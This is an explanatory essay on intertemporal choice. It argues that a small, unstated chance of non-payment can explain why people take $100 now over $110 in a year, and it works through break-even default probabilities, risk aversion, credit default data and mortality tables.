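# Why people take a smaller sure payment now over a larger one in a year: uncertainty aversion and the hidden chance of default

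## The choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one in a year

Economists and psychologists use the term intertemporal choice for any decision whose costs and benefits fall at different times, such as saving for old age or paying more for a refrigerator that uses less electricity. In the laboratory, researchers mostly study a much simpler choice between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, call these "money earlier or later" experiments, and found them in more than 60 per cent of the 222 empirical publications on discounting that they collected.

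When offered $100 today or $110 in a year, the example used in *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005), many people take the $100. Anyone who requires a return of more than 10 per cent to wait a year will do so. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) tabulates the returns people required in experiments with money, and most are well above 10 per cent. In one experiment with real payments, over waits of one month to about three years, the estimated yearly rate was 28 per cent.

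Choosing $100 now over $110 in a year needs explaining because safe savings earn far less than 10 per cent. Suppose they pay 4 per cent a year and the chooser has $1,000 in the bank. If she takes the $100 now and spends it, her account grows to $1,040 by next year. If she chooses the $110, she can still withdraw $100 to spend today. The remaining $900 grows to $936, and the $110 brings her total to $1,046. She spends the same amount today either way, but has $6 more at the end of the year if she chooses the later payment. Even strong impatience to spend therefore gives her no reason to take the $100.

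Frederick and colleagues give a more extreme example. A person with several thousand dollars in an account at 4 per cent has no evident reason to prefer $100 today to $150 in a year, yet people's answers in experiments often imply this preference. This reasoning assumes that the chooser has savings. Somebody with credit-card debt at 20 per cent does well to take $100 now over anything less than $120 in a year, since it pays off debt that would otherwise grow to $120. The reasoning also assumes that people think about their bank accounts when an experimenter offers them money, and apparently they seldom do. In *Arbitrage Or Narrow Bracketing?*, every payment was an instant electronic bank transfer, so subjects could easily profit from differences between the offers and market interest rates, but their choices still did not fit that strategy.

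The most important assumption here is that the $110 is as safe as the savings account. A bank deposit usually has a government guarantee, but an offer from an experimenter or an acquaintance is backed only by that person's word. Lenders charge unreliable borrowers much more than 4 per cent, so 10 per cent on an unsecured promise from a stranger may not be generous.

### Utility, discounting and risk

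Expected-utility theory is the standard account of choice when outcomes are uncertain. It represents how much a sum *x* is worth to a person by a number, its utility *u*(*x*). To value a gamble, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

A coin flip for $100 or nothing is therefore worth ½*u*(100) + ½*u*(0), and the person takes whichever option has the highest total.

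Risk aversion means preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value when the probabilities are known. For the coin flip, the condition is

*u*(50) > ½*u*(100) + ½*u*(0).

This holds whenever each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before it, so that a graph of *u* bends downwards. For example, if utility is the square root of the amount in dollars, $100 has a utility of 10 and $50 a utility of about 7.1. The coin flip has an expected utility of 5, the same as a sure $25.

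Time enters through the discount factor *D*, the number by which a later benefit is multiplied to give its value now:

value now = *D* × *u*(*x*).

With a one-year discount factor of 0.9, a benefit due next year counts for nine tenths as much as the same benefit today. Cohen and colleagues write that a discount factor below 1 can come from the chance of dying before the benefit arrives, an inability to foresee the future accurately, and pure time preference.

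Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later, with no risk involved. In the usual notation *ρ* (rho) is its yearly rate, and for a benefit that is certain to arrive in a year

*D* = 1/(1 + *ρ*).

A person with *ρ* equal to zero does not mind waiting in itself, but may still have a discount factor below 1 because the benefit might never come. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner. The distinction is easy to miss because choosing the $100 looks the same whatever the reason.

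### Three meanings of uncertainty aversion

Writers on delayed payment use "uncertainty aversion" to mean risk aversion, ambiguity aversion or the certainty effect. These three attitudes have little in common beyond a dislike of uncertainty, and only risk aversion is part of expected-utility theory.

Risk aversion, as above, comes from a curved utility function. When Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, speak of uncertainty aversion, they have something close to it in mind. They asked students to choose between a sure sum and 1,000 yen with a stated probability, which ran from 95 per cent down to 5 per cent, and described the answers by

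*V* = *A*/(1 + *kO*),

where *V* is the sure sum that a student found equally good, *A* is the 1,000 yen, and *O* is the odds against winning, 1/*p* − 1. With *k* equal to 1 the formula reduces to *pA*, the expected value, and a higher *k* means that the student settles for less than that. The students knew every probability, so this is risk aversion in the sense used here, although the formula contains no utility function.

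The curvature of the utility function cannot by itself make someone choose the $100. If the $110 is certain to arrive, and the chooser neither minds waiting nor expects to be richer next year, then *u*(110) is greater than *u*(100) whatever the shape of the curve. Risk aversion can affect the choice only if there is some chance of getting nothing.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Someone offered $110 in a year is not told the chance that the payment will fail, and might think it lies somewhere between 1 and 15 per cent. In the version of expected utility that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, she settles on one figure, say 6 per cent, and behaves exactly as she would if she had been told that figure. An ambiguity-averse person gives more weight to the higher chances of default, and so values the $110 at less than her best guess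 would justify.

The certainty effect is a special liking for outcomes that are completely sure. Chakraborty, Halevy and Saito (2019), in *The Relation between Behavior under Risk and over Time*, define it by what happens when both options become less likely in the same proportion. Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure $100 and a 95 per cent chance of $110. Halving both chances gives a 50 per cent chance of $100 and a 47.5 per cent chance of $110. Under the independence axiom of expected utility, the person must still be indifferent, because halving the probabilities halves each option's advantage over getting nothing. A person who shows the certainty effect now prefers the $110, because the $100 has lost the extra attraction of being sure.

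Risk aversion, ambiguity aversion and the certainty effect all push people towards the $100, so the choice alone does not show which of them influenced it. The experimenter can separate them by changing the offer. If the experimenter announces the exact chance that the $110 will fail to arrive, and the chooser believes it, ambiguity aversion no longer affects the choice. If the experimenter puts the $100 at risk as well, the certainty effect no longer applies. Risk aversion remains in both cases.

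### The default account and where it came from

The later option is a promise, and promises sometimes fail. Call any failure of the payment to reach the chooser a default, whatever the cause, and let *p* be the chooser's own probability that it will happen. The offer does not mention *p*, and the chooser may never put a number on it. But if she gives default any weight at all, she is comparing $100 for sure with a gamble that pays $110 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing. She does best to take the $100 when

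*u*(100) > (1 − *p*)*u*(110) + *p* *u*(0).

This condition has no discount factor, so a person who does not mind waiting will still take the sooner payment if *p* is large enough. A default probability of just one in eleven lowers the expected value of the later payment to $100. This default account of the choice requires only ordinary expected utility and doubt about the payer.

The idea that uncertainty makes people favour the present is much older than modern expected-utility theory. In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae, whose work Frederick and colleagues summarise, listed the uncertainty of human life among the things that discourage saving. He thought people in safe occupations and healthy countries were more frugal than people in dangerous ones, and wrote that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals".

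The formal treatment dates from Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. Yaari, who according to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* was still a doctoral candidate at Stanford at the time, studied how a person should save and spend without knowing how long he will live. Such a person has reason to weight the enjoyment of each future year by the chance of being alive for it. A later paper, *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, has the simplest version, which corresponds to one of Yaari's cases:

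*U* = *q*₁*u*(*c*₁) + *q*₂*u*(*c*₂) + …

Here *c* is consumption in each period and *q* is the probability of still being alive then. The formula contains no other discounting, so a person who follows it has no pure time preference but still gives next year less weight than this year.

In Yaari's problem, the danger is that the consumer dies. Over one year that danger is negligible for most adults, so it could hardly explain a preference for $100 now over $110 in a year. But the idea also applies to the standard choice, because the arithmetic is the same when the person survives and the payment disappears. Halevy explicitly treats uncertain lifetime as a metaphor for any situation in which planned consumption might not happen, including a broken promise, and asks how anyone could be absolutely certain that somebody will keep a promise of future reward.

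Psychologists studying personality reached a similar view. In 1954 Julian Rotter proposed that people choose an action according to how much they value its outcome and how strongly they expect the action to lead to it, and that this expectation comes from experience. On this theory, someone who has seen many promises broken will expect little from the next one. Other psychologists applied the theory to delayed rewards, and their work led to the term "implicit risk" for the risk that people attach to a delay even though the offer does not mention it.

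Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil (1989), in *Discount Rates Inferred from Decisions*, brought the implicit-risk hypothesis into economics. They asked 204 students of economics and finance questions that varied the delay (from six months to four years), the sum (from $40 to $5,000), whether the money was to be received or paid, and whether it was brought forward or put off. No single discount rate fit the answers. The implicit-risk hypothesis fit better, but so did another that they called added compensation, so the data do not show that implicit risk is the cause. *Risk in Time*, by Epper and Fehr-Duda, still starts from the same general premise, that people can rarely be sure how their decisions will turn out, especially when the consequences take time to unfold.

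### Whether default risk can explain the choice, and whether it does

Default risk can always explain a choice of the $100, because the chance of default is the chooser's private belief, and for any pair of sums some chance of default makes the smaller one the better choice. The explanation is therefore informative only when the chance it requires is one that a sensible person might believe. For someone who simply compares expected sums, preferring $100 today to $110 in a year requires a chance of default of about one in eleven, which is believable for a stranger's promise. Preferring $100 today to $150 in a year requires a chance of about one in three, and few people would distrust an ordinary payer that much.

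Whether default risk explains the choice depends on how people actually decide, and we cannot tell that from the choice alone. Halevy shows that when the future is uncertain, an outside observer sees only the overall discount factor, which is the product of pure time preference and the survival probability (the probability that the promise is still good when the payment falls due). Suppose the product is 0.90, so that the $110 is worth $99 today to a person who values each dollar equally. She might not mind waiting at all and put the chance of default at 10 per cent. She might trust the payer completely and have a pure time preference of about 11 per cent a year. Or she might have a pure time preference of 5 per cent and put the chance of default at 5.5 per cent. In all three cases, she takes the $100.

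Experimenters have usually told subjects to assume that the later payment is certain. Frederick and colleagues doubt that subjects do assume this, or even can, because delay and uncertainty nearly always come together in ordinary life. They cite a questionnaire by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil, which asked students to imagine going to collect money they had earned from a "financially solid" public institute, only to learn that it was "temporarily short of funds". A student who demanded a high return for waiting may have been thinking mainly about whether the institute would ever pay. Frederick and colleagues allow that such data might show no pure time preference once this and the other complications were controlled for, but establishing that would take direct evidence about subjects' beliefs.

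Takahashi and colleagues had 31 students in Tokyo choose between immediate and delayed sums, then asked how sure they were that they would get the delayed money, for waits from one week to 25 years. The students' confidence fell as the wait grew, and those whose confidence fell faster also discounted delayed money more steeply, as the default account predicts. But the researchers also estimated how much each student marked down a delayed sum for a given amount of doubt, and this measure had no significant correlation with how steeply the student discounted delay. They concluded that caution about the future does not account for the discounting. The evidence is weak both for and against the default account. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate correlation, the money was hypothetical, and the students reported their doubts only after choosing, so some may have reported low confidence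 to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

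## How a small chance of non-payment explains the choice

The default account of choosing $100 today over $110 in a year has four premises:

1. The chooser maximises expected utility.
2. The $100 is certain, because she gets it on the spot.
3. The $110 fails to arrive with probability *p*, and in that case she gets nothing.
4. She does not otherwise mind waiting, so she has no pure time preference.

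Given these premises, she takes the $100 whenever *p* exceeds the break-even default probability, at which she values the two options equally. The lower this break-even probability is, the more believable the account.

In the simple form of expected utility used here, only the overall chance of payment matters, not when she learns whether the money will come. Other theories drop this assumption. For example, *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) bases discounting on the surprise people anticipate as a risk resolves. Its formula for a delayed gamble depends on whether the risk of the delay or the risk of the gamble resolves first.

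For very large sums, the timing matters in any case because uncertainty interferes with planning. Frederick and colleagues point out that a 90 per cent chance of $10 million in fifteen years is worth much less than a guaranteed $9 million on the same date, because the person waiting cannot safely adjust her spending in the meantime. Few people plan their spending around $110, so the simple form is enough here.

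### Deriving the break-even probability

The chooser is indifferent between the two options when

*u*(100) = (1 − *p*)*u*(110) + *p* *u*(0).

Solving for *p* gives the break-even default probability:

*p*\* = [*u*(110) − *u*(100)] / [*u*(110) − *u*(0)].

The numerator is the extra utility of the larger sum, and the denominator is the difference in utility between receiving the $110 and receiving nothing. For someone who values every dollar equally, *p*\* is 10/110, or one in eleven, as in the previous section.

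That figure is too high for anyone with a savings account. At 4 per cent interest, $100 today becomes $104 by the time the $110 falls due, so waiting earns her only $6 more, and the break-even probability is

*p*\* = 1 − 104/110 ≈ 0.055.

A default rate of about one in eighteen is therefore enough to make the $100 the better choice. As in the earlier savings example, this is true no matter how impatient she is, as long as she has money in the bank to spend today.

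The break-even probability of default is low because she gains only $6 by waiting if the payer keeps the promise and loses $104 if he does not. She should therefore wait only if the odds of payment are better than about 17 to 1. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, express the same idea as a risk-adjusted interest rate. They multiply the promised return by the chance of the later payment divided by the chance of the sooner one. Here the promised return is 1.10 and the sooner payment is certain, so a default probability of 5.5 per cent cuts the return to 1.04, which is what the bank pays.

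A default need not be total. If the chooser can expect to recover half the sum after a default, she gets $55 instead of nothing, and the break-even condition becomes

104 = (1 − *p*) × 110 + *p* × 55.

The solution is 6/55, or 10.9 per cent, twice the earlier figure because she now loses half as much in each default. If someone expects a default to mean late or partial payment rather than none, the chance of default must therefore be much higher before she should refuse the $110.

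### How much risk aversion adds

Risk aversion lowers the break-even probability. Suppose the chooser's utility is the square root of the payment, and she considers the payment by itself, without regard to what she already owns. Then

*p*\* = 1 − √(104/110) ≈ 0.028.

For this person, a 1-in-36 chance of default is enough to cancel the benefit of waiting. The extra $6 adds little utility because it comes on top of a much larger sum, while a default also costs her the first few dollars, which add the most. If she recovers half the sum after a default, she keeps those first dollars, and risk aversion makes much less difference. Her break-even chance of default is then 9.4 per cent, against 10.9 per cent for someone who values every dollar equally.

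Standard theory, however, applies the utility function to everything a person has. If the chooser will have $50,000 next year apart from this payment, and her utility is the square root of the total, then

*p*\* = (√50,110 − √50,104) / (√50,110 − √50,000) ≈ 0.055.

Risk aversion now changes the figure by only a few thousandths of a percentage point, because the square-root curve bends noticeably between $0 and $110 but is almost straight between $50,000 and $50,110. Cohen and colleagues derive the same result for studies of discounting. When they assume that people spend each payment as soon as they receive it, risk aversion lowers the discount rate that a given choice implies, but the effect disappears as the person's other spending grows.

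A more sharply curved utility function does not solve the problem. Economists measure curvature by the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when wealth rises by 1 per cent. The coefficient is one half for square-root utility, but it would have to be about 590 to bring the break-even probability down to 2.8 per cent for someone with $50,000. An extra dollar would then be worth less than a hundred-thousandth as much to her if she were $1,000 richer, and nobody values money like that.

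*Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) argues that the declining value of extra wealth cannot plausibly explain why people refuse small gambles. Suppose a person refuses a coin flip on which she would lose $10 or win $11. The eleven dollars she might win are then worth no more to her than the ten she might lose, so on average each is worth at most 10/11 as much. Since the value of a dollar never rises with wealth, the last dollar she might win is worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar would be if she were $21 poorer than after winning. If she would also refuse the bet when she was $21 richer, the value falls by at least another eleventh, and so on. This leads to the absurd conclusion that someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum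 whatever. The general theorem, in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, requires only that the utility function for wealth be concave, meaning that it bends downwards.

Yet people do avoid small risks. Rabin argues that they feel losses more keenly than gains and judge each risk in isolation, so they may refuse a favourable bet once but accept a hundred such bets together. Schechter, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, found evidence that people judge choices in isolation, a habit called narrow bracketing. Assuming that people could not save, Schechter estimated an average coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1.92, which is believable. Under the more realistic assumption that they could choose between spending today and saving, the coefficients ran to four digits.

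People who judge the $110 in isolation may therefore refuse it at a default probability of 2 or 3 per cent. But they are no longer maximising expected utility over their wealth, so the first premise holds for them only in a modified form. The explanation based on default does not depend on this modification, because a 5.5 per cent chance that a stranger will forget, move away or run out of money is already modest.

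### Which refusals a believable doubt can explain

The break-even probability, the lowest chance of default that would justify taking $100 today, depends heavily on the offer. The table gives it for each offer, assuming 4 per cent interest on the yearly offers and ignoring interest on the four-week offer, which would be about 30 cents.

| Later option | Every dollar valued equally | Square-root utility of the payment alone |
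|---|---|---|
| $110 in a year | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| $110 in a year, half recovered after default | 10.9% | 9.4% |
| $110 in four weeks | 9.1% | 4.7% |
| $150 in a year | 30.7% | 16.7% |

Square-root utility over total wealth of $50,000 gives the same figures as the first column, to one decimal place.

Distrust alone still cannot easily explain refusing $150 in a year, because even the strongly risk-averse person in the last column would refuse it only if they put the chance of default at one in six or more.

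The four-week offer looks easier to explain, since a 9 per cent chance of default over four weeks is not extreme. In a study by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma that Frederick and colleagues describe, 82 per cent of one group preferred 100 florins at once to 110 florins a month later. But if the chance of default is 9 per cent in every four weeks, the chance of no default in the thirteen such periods of a year is (10/11)¹³, or 29 per cent, which leaves about a 71 per cent chance of default within the year. Anyone who believed this would refuse $300 in a year, too. She can avoid this conclusion only by supposing that the risk does not keep growing at the same pace, for instance because most bad payers default early.

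By the same conversion, if distrust were the only cause and the subjects valued every dollar equally, the 28 per cent yearly discount rate from the experiment with real payments mentioned earlier would imply a default probability of 1 − 1.04/1.28, or about 19 per cent a year. At that rate, a payment due in three years would have a 54 per cent chance of arriving.

Choices about much larger sums from a very reliable payer are a harder test of this explanation. John Warner and Saul Pleeter studied more than 60,000 members of the US armed forces who chose between a lump sum and yearly payments when they left during a downsizing. A sergeant with nine years of service could have $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. According to Frederick and colleagues, the two options were generally worth the same at a discount rate of 17.5 per cent, while the market interest rate was 7 per cent.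 Over half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

Default risk alone would justify this choice for a risk-neutral person only if they saw a chance of about 9 per cent each year that the payments would stop for good. The payments would then have less than one chance in five of lasting the full eighteen years. Few soldiers can have thought the US government that unreliable. The choice is not clear evidence of impatience either, since Cohen and colleagues note that people who chose the yearly payments had to stay on in a kind of reserve role, which some may have wanted to avoid. Others may have had high-interest debts to pay off.

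The size of the sum creates another difficulty. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, tested 13,629 people in 61 countries for five irregularities in choices over time and found them at consistent rates across the sample. One of the five is a greater willingness to wait when the sums are larger. A person might prefer $500 now to $550 in a year, for example, but $5,500 in a year to $5,000 now. For someone who values every dollar equally, the break-even default probability is 5.5 per cent in both cases. Square-root utility of the payment alone gives 2.8 per cent in both. Square-root utility of total wealth makes the problem slightly worse, because diminishing utility affects the larger sum more and lowers its break-even probability to 5.3 per cent. The same level of distrust therefore cannot explain both choices. The chooser must believe that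 the larger promise is safer, perhaps because she imagines a contract behind it, although a larger debt also gives the payer more reason to default.

### Why one choice cannot separate impatience from distrust

So far the calculations have assumed either that the chooser does not mind waiting or that she uses her savings to get round it. Now suppose that she does mind waiting and ignores her bank account. Let *D* be the discount factor that she would apply to a payment she was sure of. If she values every dollar equally, she takes the $100 when

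100 > *D* × (1 − *p*) × 110.

As the previous section explained, only the product of *D* and 1 − *p* shows in her choice. If she takes the $100, an observer learns that the product is below 0.909 and nothing more. In terms of yearly returns, a person with pure time preference *ρ* and default probability *p* requires a return of

(1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *p*) − 1.

Halevy shows that when impatience and distrust both act continuously over time, their rates add up, so 6 per cent of one and 4 per cent of the other are indistinguishable from 10 per cent of either alone.

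Asking more questions of the same kind does not separate the two factors. An experimenter can raise the later sum step by step until the chooser agrees to wait. If she refuses $115 and accepts $120, the product lies between 0.83 and 0.87, but any split between its factors remains possible. Even the estimate of the product is not very reliable, because answers depend on the order of the questions. Frederick and colleagues warn that people are more likely to accept $120 next year after an offer of $103 than after an offer of $140. Neither a settled belief about the payer's honesty nor a settled attitude to waiting should change in this way.

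A curved utility function adds a third unknown. The condition for taking the $100 becomes

*u*(100) − *u*(0) > *D* × (1 − *p*) × [*u*(110) − *u*(0)],

so the observer must also know the shape of *u*. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences*, addressed this by measuring the risk aversion of Danish adults alongside their choices over time. Because the subjects were generally risk averse, the estimated discount rates came out significantly lower than those in earlier studies. The correction removes the effect of curvature but cannot divide what remains between impatience and distrust. It also depends on how people use the money. The data fitted best on the assumption that subjects spent each payment when they received it, and under this assumption curvature matters even for small sums.

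The problem largely disappears if a chooser makes full use of her savings account. The market interest rate then replaces her own attitude to waiting, so *D* is 1/1.04 however patient she is. If she values every dollar equally and still demands 10 per cent from the experimenter, the difference must come from doubt about payment or from something else that makes the later payment less convenient. But as the previous section described, people in these experiments seldom seem to reason this way.

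Cohen and colleagues report an experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales in which participants could take a cheque immediately or a larger amount two weeks later. More than half of those who took the immediate cheque then waited more than two weeks to cash it, so they can hardly have been desperate to spend the money. They may have wanted the payment safely in hand, as the default account would suggest, although holding a cheque removes only part of the risk because it may still go unpaid.

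The same ambiguity affects studies of behaviour outside the laboratory. Buyers who chose cheap but inefficient electric water heaters acted as if they discounted future savings on electricity at 243 per cent a year. Frederick and colleagues list several possible reasons besides impatience, including that buyers did not believe the promised savings. Either doubt or impatience could lead a buyer to choose the cheaper heater, so the choice alone does not show which was responsible.

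To tell impatience from distrust, a researcher has to change the risk without changing the wait. Under expected utility, if the sooner payment arrives with probability *q*₁ and the later one with probability *q*₂, the chooser compares *q*₁*u*(100) with *D* × *q*₂*u*(110), taking the utility of nothing as zero. As Andreoni and Sprenger emphasise, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters, so she should choose the same way when they are 100 and 80 per cent as when they are 50 and 40 per cent. If the two payments are equally likely to fail, the risk cancels out, and a person who took the $100 only because she distrusted the promise should switch to the $110, while a sufficiently impatient person should still take the $100.

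## Why a promised payment might fail

The break-even default probability for $110 in a year is 5.5 per cent. Whether that is a reasonable estimate of the risk depends on what can make a promised payment fail and how often that happens.

Some mishaps are full defaults, in which the chooser never receives the money. In others she receives it but ends up with less value than the payer promised. The distinction matters if she dislikes risk. If she knows that collecting the $110 will cost her $6, she ends up with $104, exactly what $100 would have become in her savings account, and her attitude to risk doesn't affect her choice. A 5.5 per cent chance of losing the whole $110 also costs her $6 on average, but a person with square-root utility for the payment alone would switch to the $100 at only a 2.8 per cent chance of losing it.

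### Payers who run out of money

Insolvency is the best-measured cause, because lenders count it carefully. The credit-rating company S&P grades firms by how likely they are to repay their debts. According to S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025), 3.94 per cent of firms with speculative grades (BB+ or lower) defaulted in 2024, compared with 0.03 per cent of firms with higher grades. The long-run yearly average is 0.14 per cent for firms graded BBB, 2.93 per cent for B and 26.12 per cent for the weakest group, CCC/C. Default rates also vary with the economy, and the speculative rate ranged from 0.63 per cent in 1981 to 11.02 per cent in 1991.

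Many of these defaults were partial. Nearly 60 per cent of those in 2024 were distressed exchanges, in which a struggling firm persuades its creditors to accept materially less than it promised. A creditor who expects to recover some of the money can tolerate a much higher chance of default, as in the half-recovery example in the previous section.

For individuals, the nearest equivalent is the charge-off rate at banks, which is the yearly percentage of loans that banks remove from their books as losses, after subtracting whatever they recover (Federal Reserve, *Charge-Off and Delinquency Rates on Loans and Leases at Commercial Banks*). The rate for credit card loans was 4.11 per cent at the end of 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Charge-Off Rate on Credit Card Loans, All Commercial Banks*). For consumer loans of all kinds at the 100 largest banks, it was 2.66 per cent in the second quarter of 2026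 (Federal Reserve, *Charge-Off Rate on Consumer Loans, Banks Ranked 1st to 100th Largest*).

If the promise of $110 were as risky as the average credit-card debt, it would be worth 110 × (1 − 0.0411), or $105.48, on average at the end of the year. That is slightly more than the $104 from the bank. But banks choose their customers and can ruin the credit record of anyone who doesn't pay, so a stranger's informal promise may be riskier. A university that pays the subjects of an experiment is presumably much safer. Any payer is more likely to become insolvent during a longer wait.

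### Payers who forget or lose touch

Nobody keeps official statistics on forgotten promises, but the chance of default must be close to zero for a payment from an employer's payroll system, and several per cent a year seems possible for one from a casual acquaintance. In Halevy's example, the chooser has only just met the payer and may not know where to find them when the money is due. The longer the wait, the more likely the payer is to forget or the two are to lose touch. Forgetting usually only delays the payment, because a reminder often fixes it, but the chooser can't remind a payer who has vanished.

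### Payees who die, move or lose the claim

The danger in Yaari's original problem is death, which official life tables measure precisely. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on American mortality in 2023, puts the chance of dying within a year at 0.21 per cent for a man of 30 and 0.09 per cent for a woman of 30. At 65 the figures are 1.65 and 1.02 per cent. The risk grows with a longer wait, especially for older people. About 2.5 per cent of 30-year-old men die within ten years, compared with about 21 per cent of 65-year-old men.

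The yearly risk of death does not reach 5.5 per cent until about age 80 for men and 83 for women. Even then, it is a weaker reason to take the $100 than it seems if the chooser has savings and will spend $100 today either way. Waiting leaves her $6 better off if she lives, and if she dies she has no use for the money under either option. The risk of death counts against the $110 only if she cares about her heirs and the promise lapses when she dies, since her bank balance would pass to them. If she has no savings, waiting means giving up something she could have enjoyed today, so the ordinary discount for mortality applies.

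A living payee can also lose the money. She may change her address, mislay a cheque or forget about the debt. These risks grow with the wait, but most are partly under her control. Somebody who knows she is disorganised has a sensible reason to take the $100 now, even if she trusts the payer completely.

### Payments that arrive but are worth less

Collecting a payment may involve a trip, a form or a bank charge. This bother makes the payment worth less without putting it at risk, and it hardly depends on the length of the wait. It matters more for small sums. Suppose someone would give up $20 to avoid the bother of collecting later, but would be handed the sooner payment directly. To her, $110 in a year is then worth $90, less than the $104 that $100 would become in the bank. But $5,500 in a year is worth $5,480, more than the $5,200 that $5,000 would become. A fixed deduction like this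 can therefore help explain why people wait more readily for large sums, which the same level of distrust for small and large sums could not.

Inflation also reduces what a payment will buy, and a longer wait reduces it more. If prices rise 3 per cent in a year, $110 will then buy only what $106.80 buys today, and at 10 per cent inflation it would buy only what $100 buys today. But this comparison applies only to someone who would spend the $100 at once. Money in a savings account loses purchasing power at the same rate, so a saver is still choosing between $104 and $110 in a year.

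### How lenders price the same risk

Lenders face the chooser's problem every day and solve it by charging more to borrowers they trust less. Suppose a safe loan earns a yearly rate *r*, the borrower defaults with probability *p*, and in a default the lender loses a share *L* of the debt. The lender breaks even at the rate *R* for which

(1 + *R*)(1 − *pL*) = 1 + *r*.

When the risk is small, the extra interest is roughly the default probability times the share lost:

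*R* − *r* ≈ *pL*.

Leveraged loans, which banks and funds make to companies that already have heavy debts, are one example. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Projects U.S. Leveraged-Loan Default Rate at 4.5% in 2027* (2026) reports a default rate of 1.96 per cent for October 2026 and recoveries of about 36 cents on the dollar. The expected loss is 1.96 × 0.64, or about 1.25 per cent a year, so a lender needs about 1.25 percentage points of extra interest to break even. The Federal Reserve's charge-off rates are already net of recoveries, so they don't need this adjustment.

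Actual interest rates are an imperfect guide to expected defaults because they also have to cover the lender's running costs and usually include a reward for bearing losses that tend to come all at once in a recession. The weakest corporate bonds pay over 12 percentage points more than US government debt, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). With the same recovery of 36 cents, the rule implies a default rate of about 19 per cent a year. S&P's long-run average is higher, at 26 per cent, although its group includes firms with even lower grades.

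Someone who chooses $110 in a year over $100 now is in effect lending the payer $100 at 10 per cent, 6 points more than her bank pays. If she would recover nothing after a default, the rule gives a break-even default probability of 6 per cent, close to the exact 5.5. In the credit market, 10 per cent is a fair rate for lending to someone a little riskier than the average credit-card debtor. For $150, the break-even probability is 30.7 per cent, higher than the average default rate among firms in S&P's weakest group.

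### Why the payer would keep the promise

Default rates on loans describe borrowers who face courts and credit records. Informal promises are harder to enforce, so the payer is freer to break them. Suppose he owes the chooser $100 and offers to pay $110 in a year instead. If he cares only about money, nobody can punish him, and the two will never deal with each other again, he will be $110 better off if he doesn't pay. A chooser who knows all this should take the $100 however large the later sum is, because a payer who does not intend to pay can promise any amount.

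Most payers have something to lose by defaulting. If a shopkeeper earns $20 a month from a regular customer and fails to pay her $110 he owes, he will be worse off within six months if she takes her business elsewhere. This protects her only as long as he expects her to keep coming. If she is a student who will leave town in the summer, a payment he owes her in a year is less safe than one he owes her in a month.

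The law gives little protection to someone promised $110, because the time and fees needed to pursue the claim may be worth more than the money owed. She would have good reason to sue over $5,500, so the larger promise is safer if she could easily find the payer and prove the debt.

The chance that the payer will refuse is thus partly a belief about his character and partly a belief about his situation. Let *h* be the chance that he would pay without any pressure, and *e* the chance that, if he is not that kind of person, he still has enough to lose. Then

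chance of refusal = (1 − *h*)(1 − *e*).

Someone might think that one payer in five would cheat if he could, but that three in four of those have too much to lose. She would then put the chance of being cheated at 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 per cent. Adding 1 per cent for insolvency or forgetfulness brings the chance of non-payment to about 6 per cent, which is enough to justify taking the $100. For a university laboratory, *e*, the share of would-be cheats with too much to lose, should be close to 1, since the researchers need willing subjects next year and cannot keep the money they fail to hand over.

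Experience changes people's beliefs about whether a promise will be kept. Halevy cites a 1956 study by the psychologist Alvin Mahrer, who found that children chose delayed rewards more often after he had strengthened their trust in the person making the promise. The children's choices may have changed without any change in their patience.

### When a generous offer is a warning

The chooser may also have reason to distrust a payer who offers more. Suppose 5 per cent of payers are swindlers, who never pay, and the rest are honest and always do. Promising more costs a swindler nothing, so 90 per cent of swindlers offer $150 for a year's wait, but only 10 per cent of honest payers do. Everyone else offers $110.

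Out of 1,000 payers, 50 are swindlers, and 45 of them offer $150. Of the 950 honest payers, 95 do. The chance that an offer of $150 comes from a swindler is therefore

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32 per cent.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The chooser started with a default probability of 5 per cent, and the offer alone raised it to 32 per cent. The $150 is now worth about $102 on average, slightly less than the $104 she would have if she took the $100 and saved it.

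With an offer of $110, the chance of default falls to about 0.6 per cent, because only 5 swindlers make that offer, compared with 855 honest payers, so the offer is worth more than $109. A rational person could therefore accept $110 from one payer and refuse $150 from another. This weakens the earlier argument that distrust cannot easily explain a refusal of $150, because that argument assumed that the chooser's doubt does not depend on the amount offered.

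The result depends heavily on the numbers, though. If 20 per cent of honest payers offered $150, rather than 10 per cent, the chance of a swindler would be about 19 per cent and she should wait. Swindlers have good reason to offer $110 like everybody else once people start refusing $150. If swindlers and honest payers make the same offers, the amount is no help in telling them apart, and the default probability goes back to 5 per cent. The example also doesn't fit an experiment in which one researcher asks the same person about $103, $120 and $140 in turn, because a higher figure from the same payer is no evidence against him.

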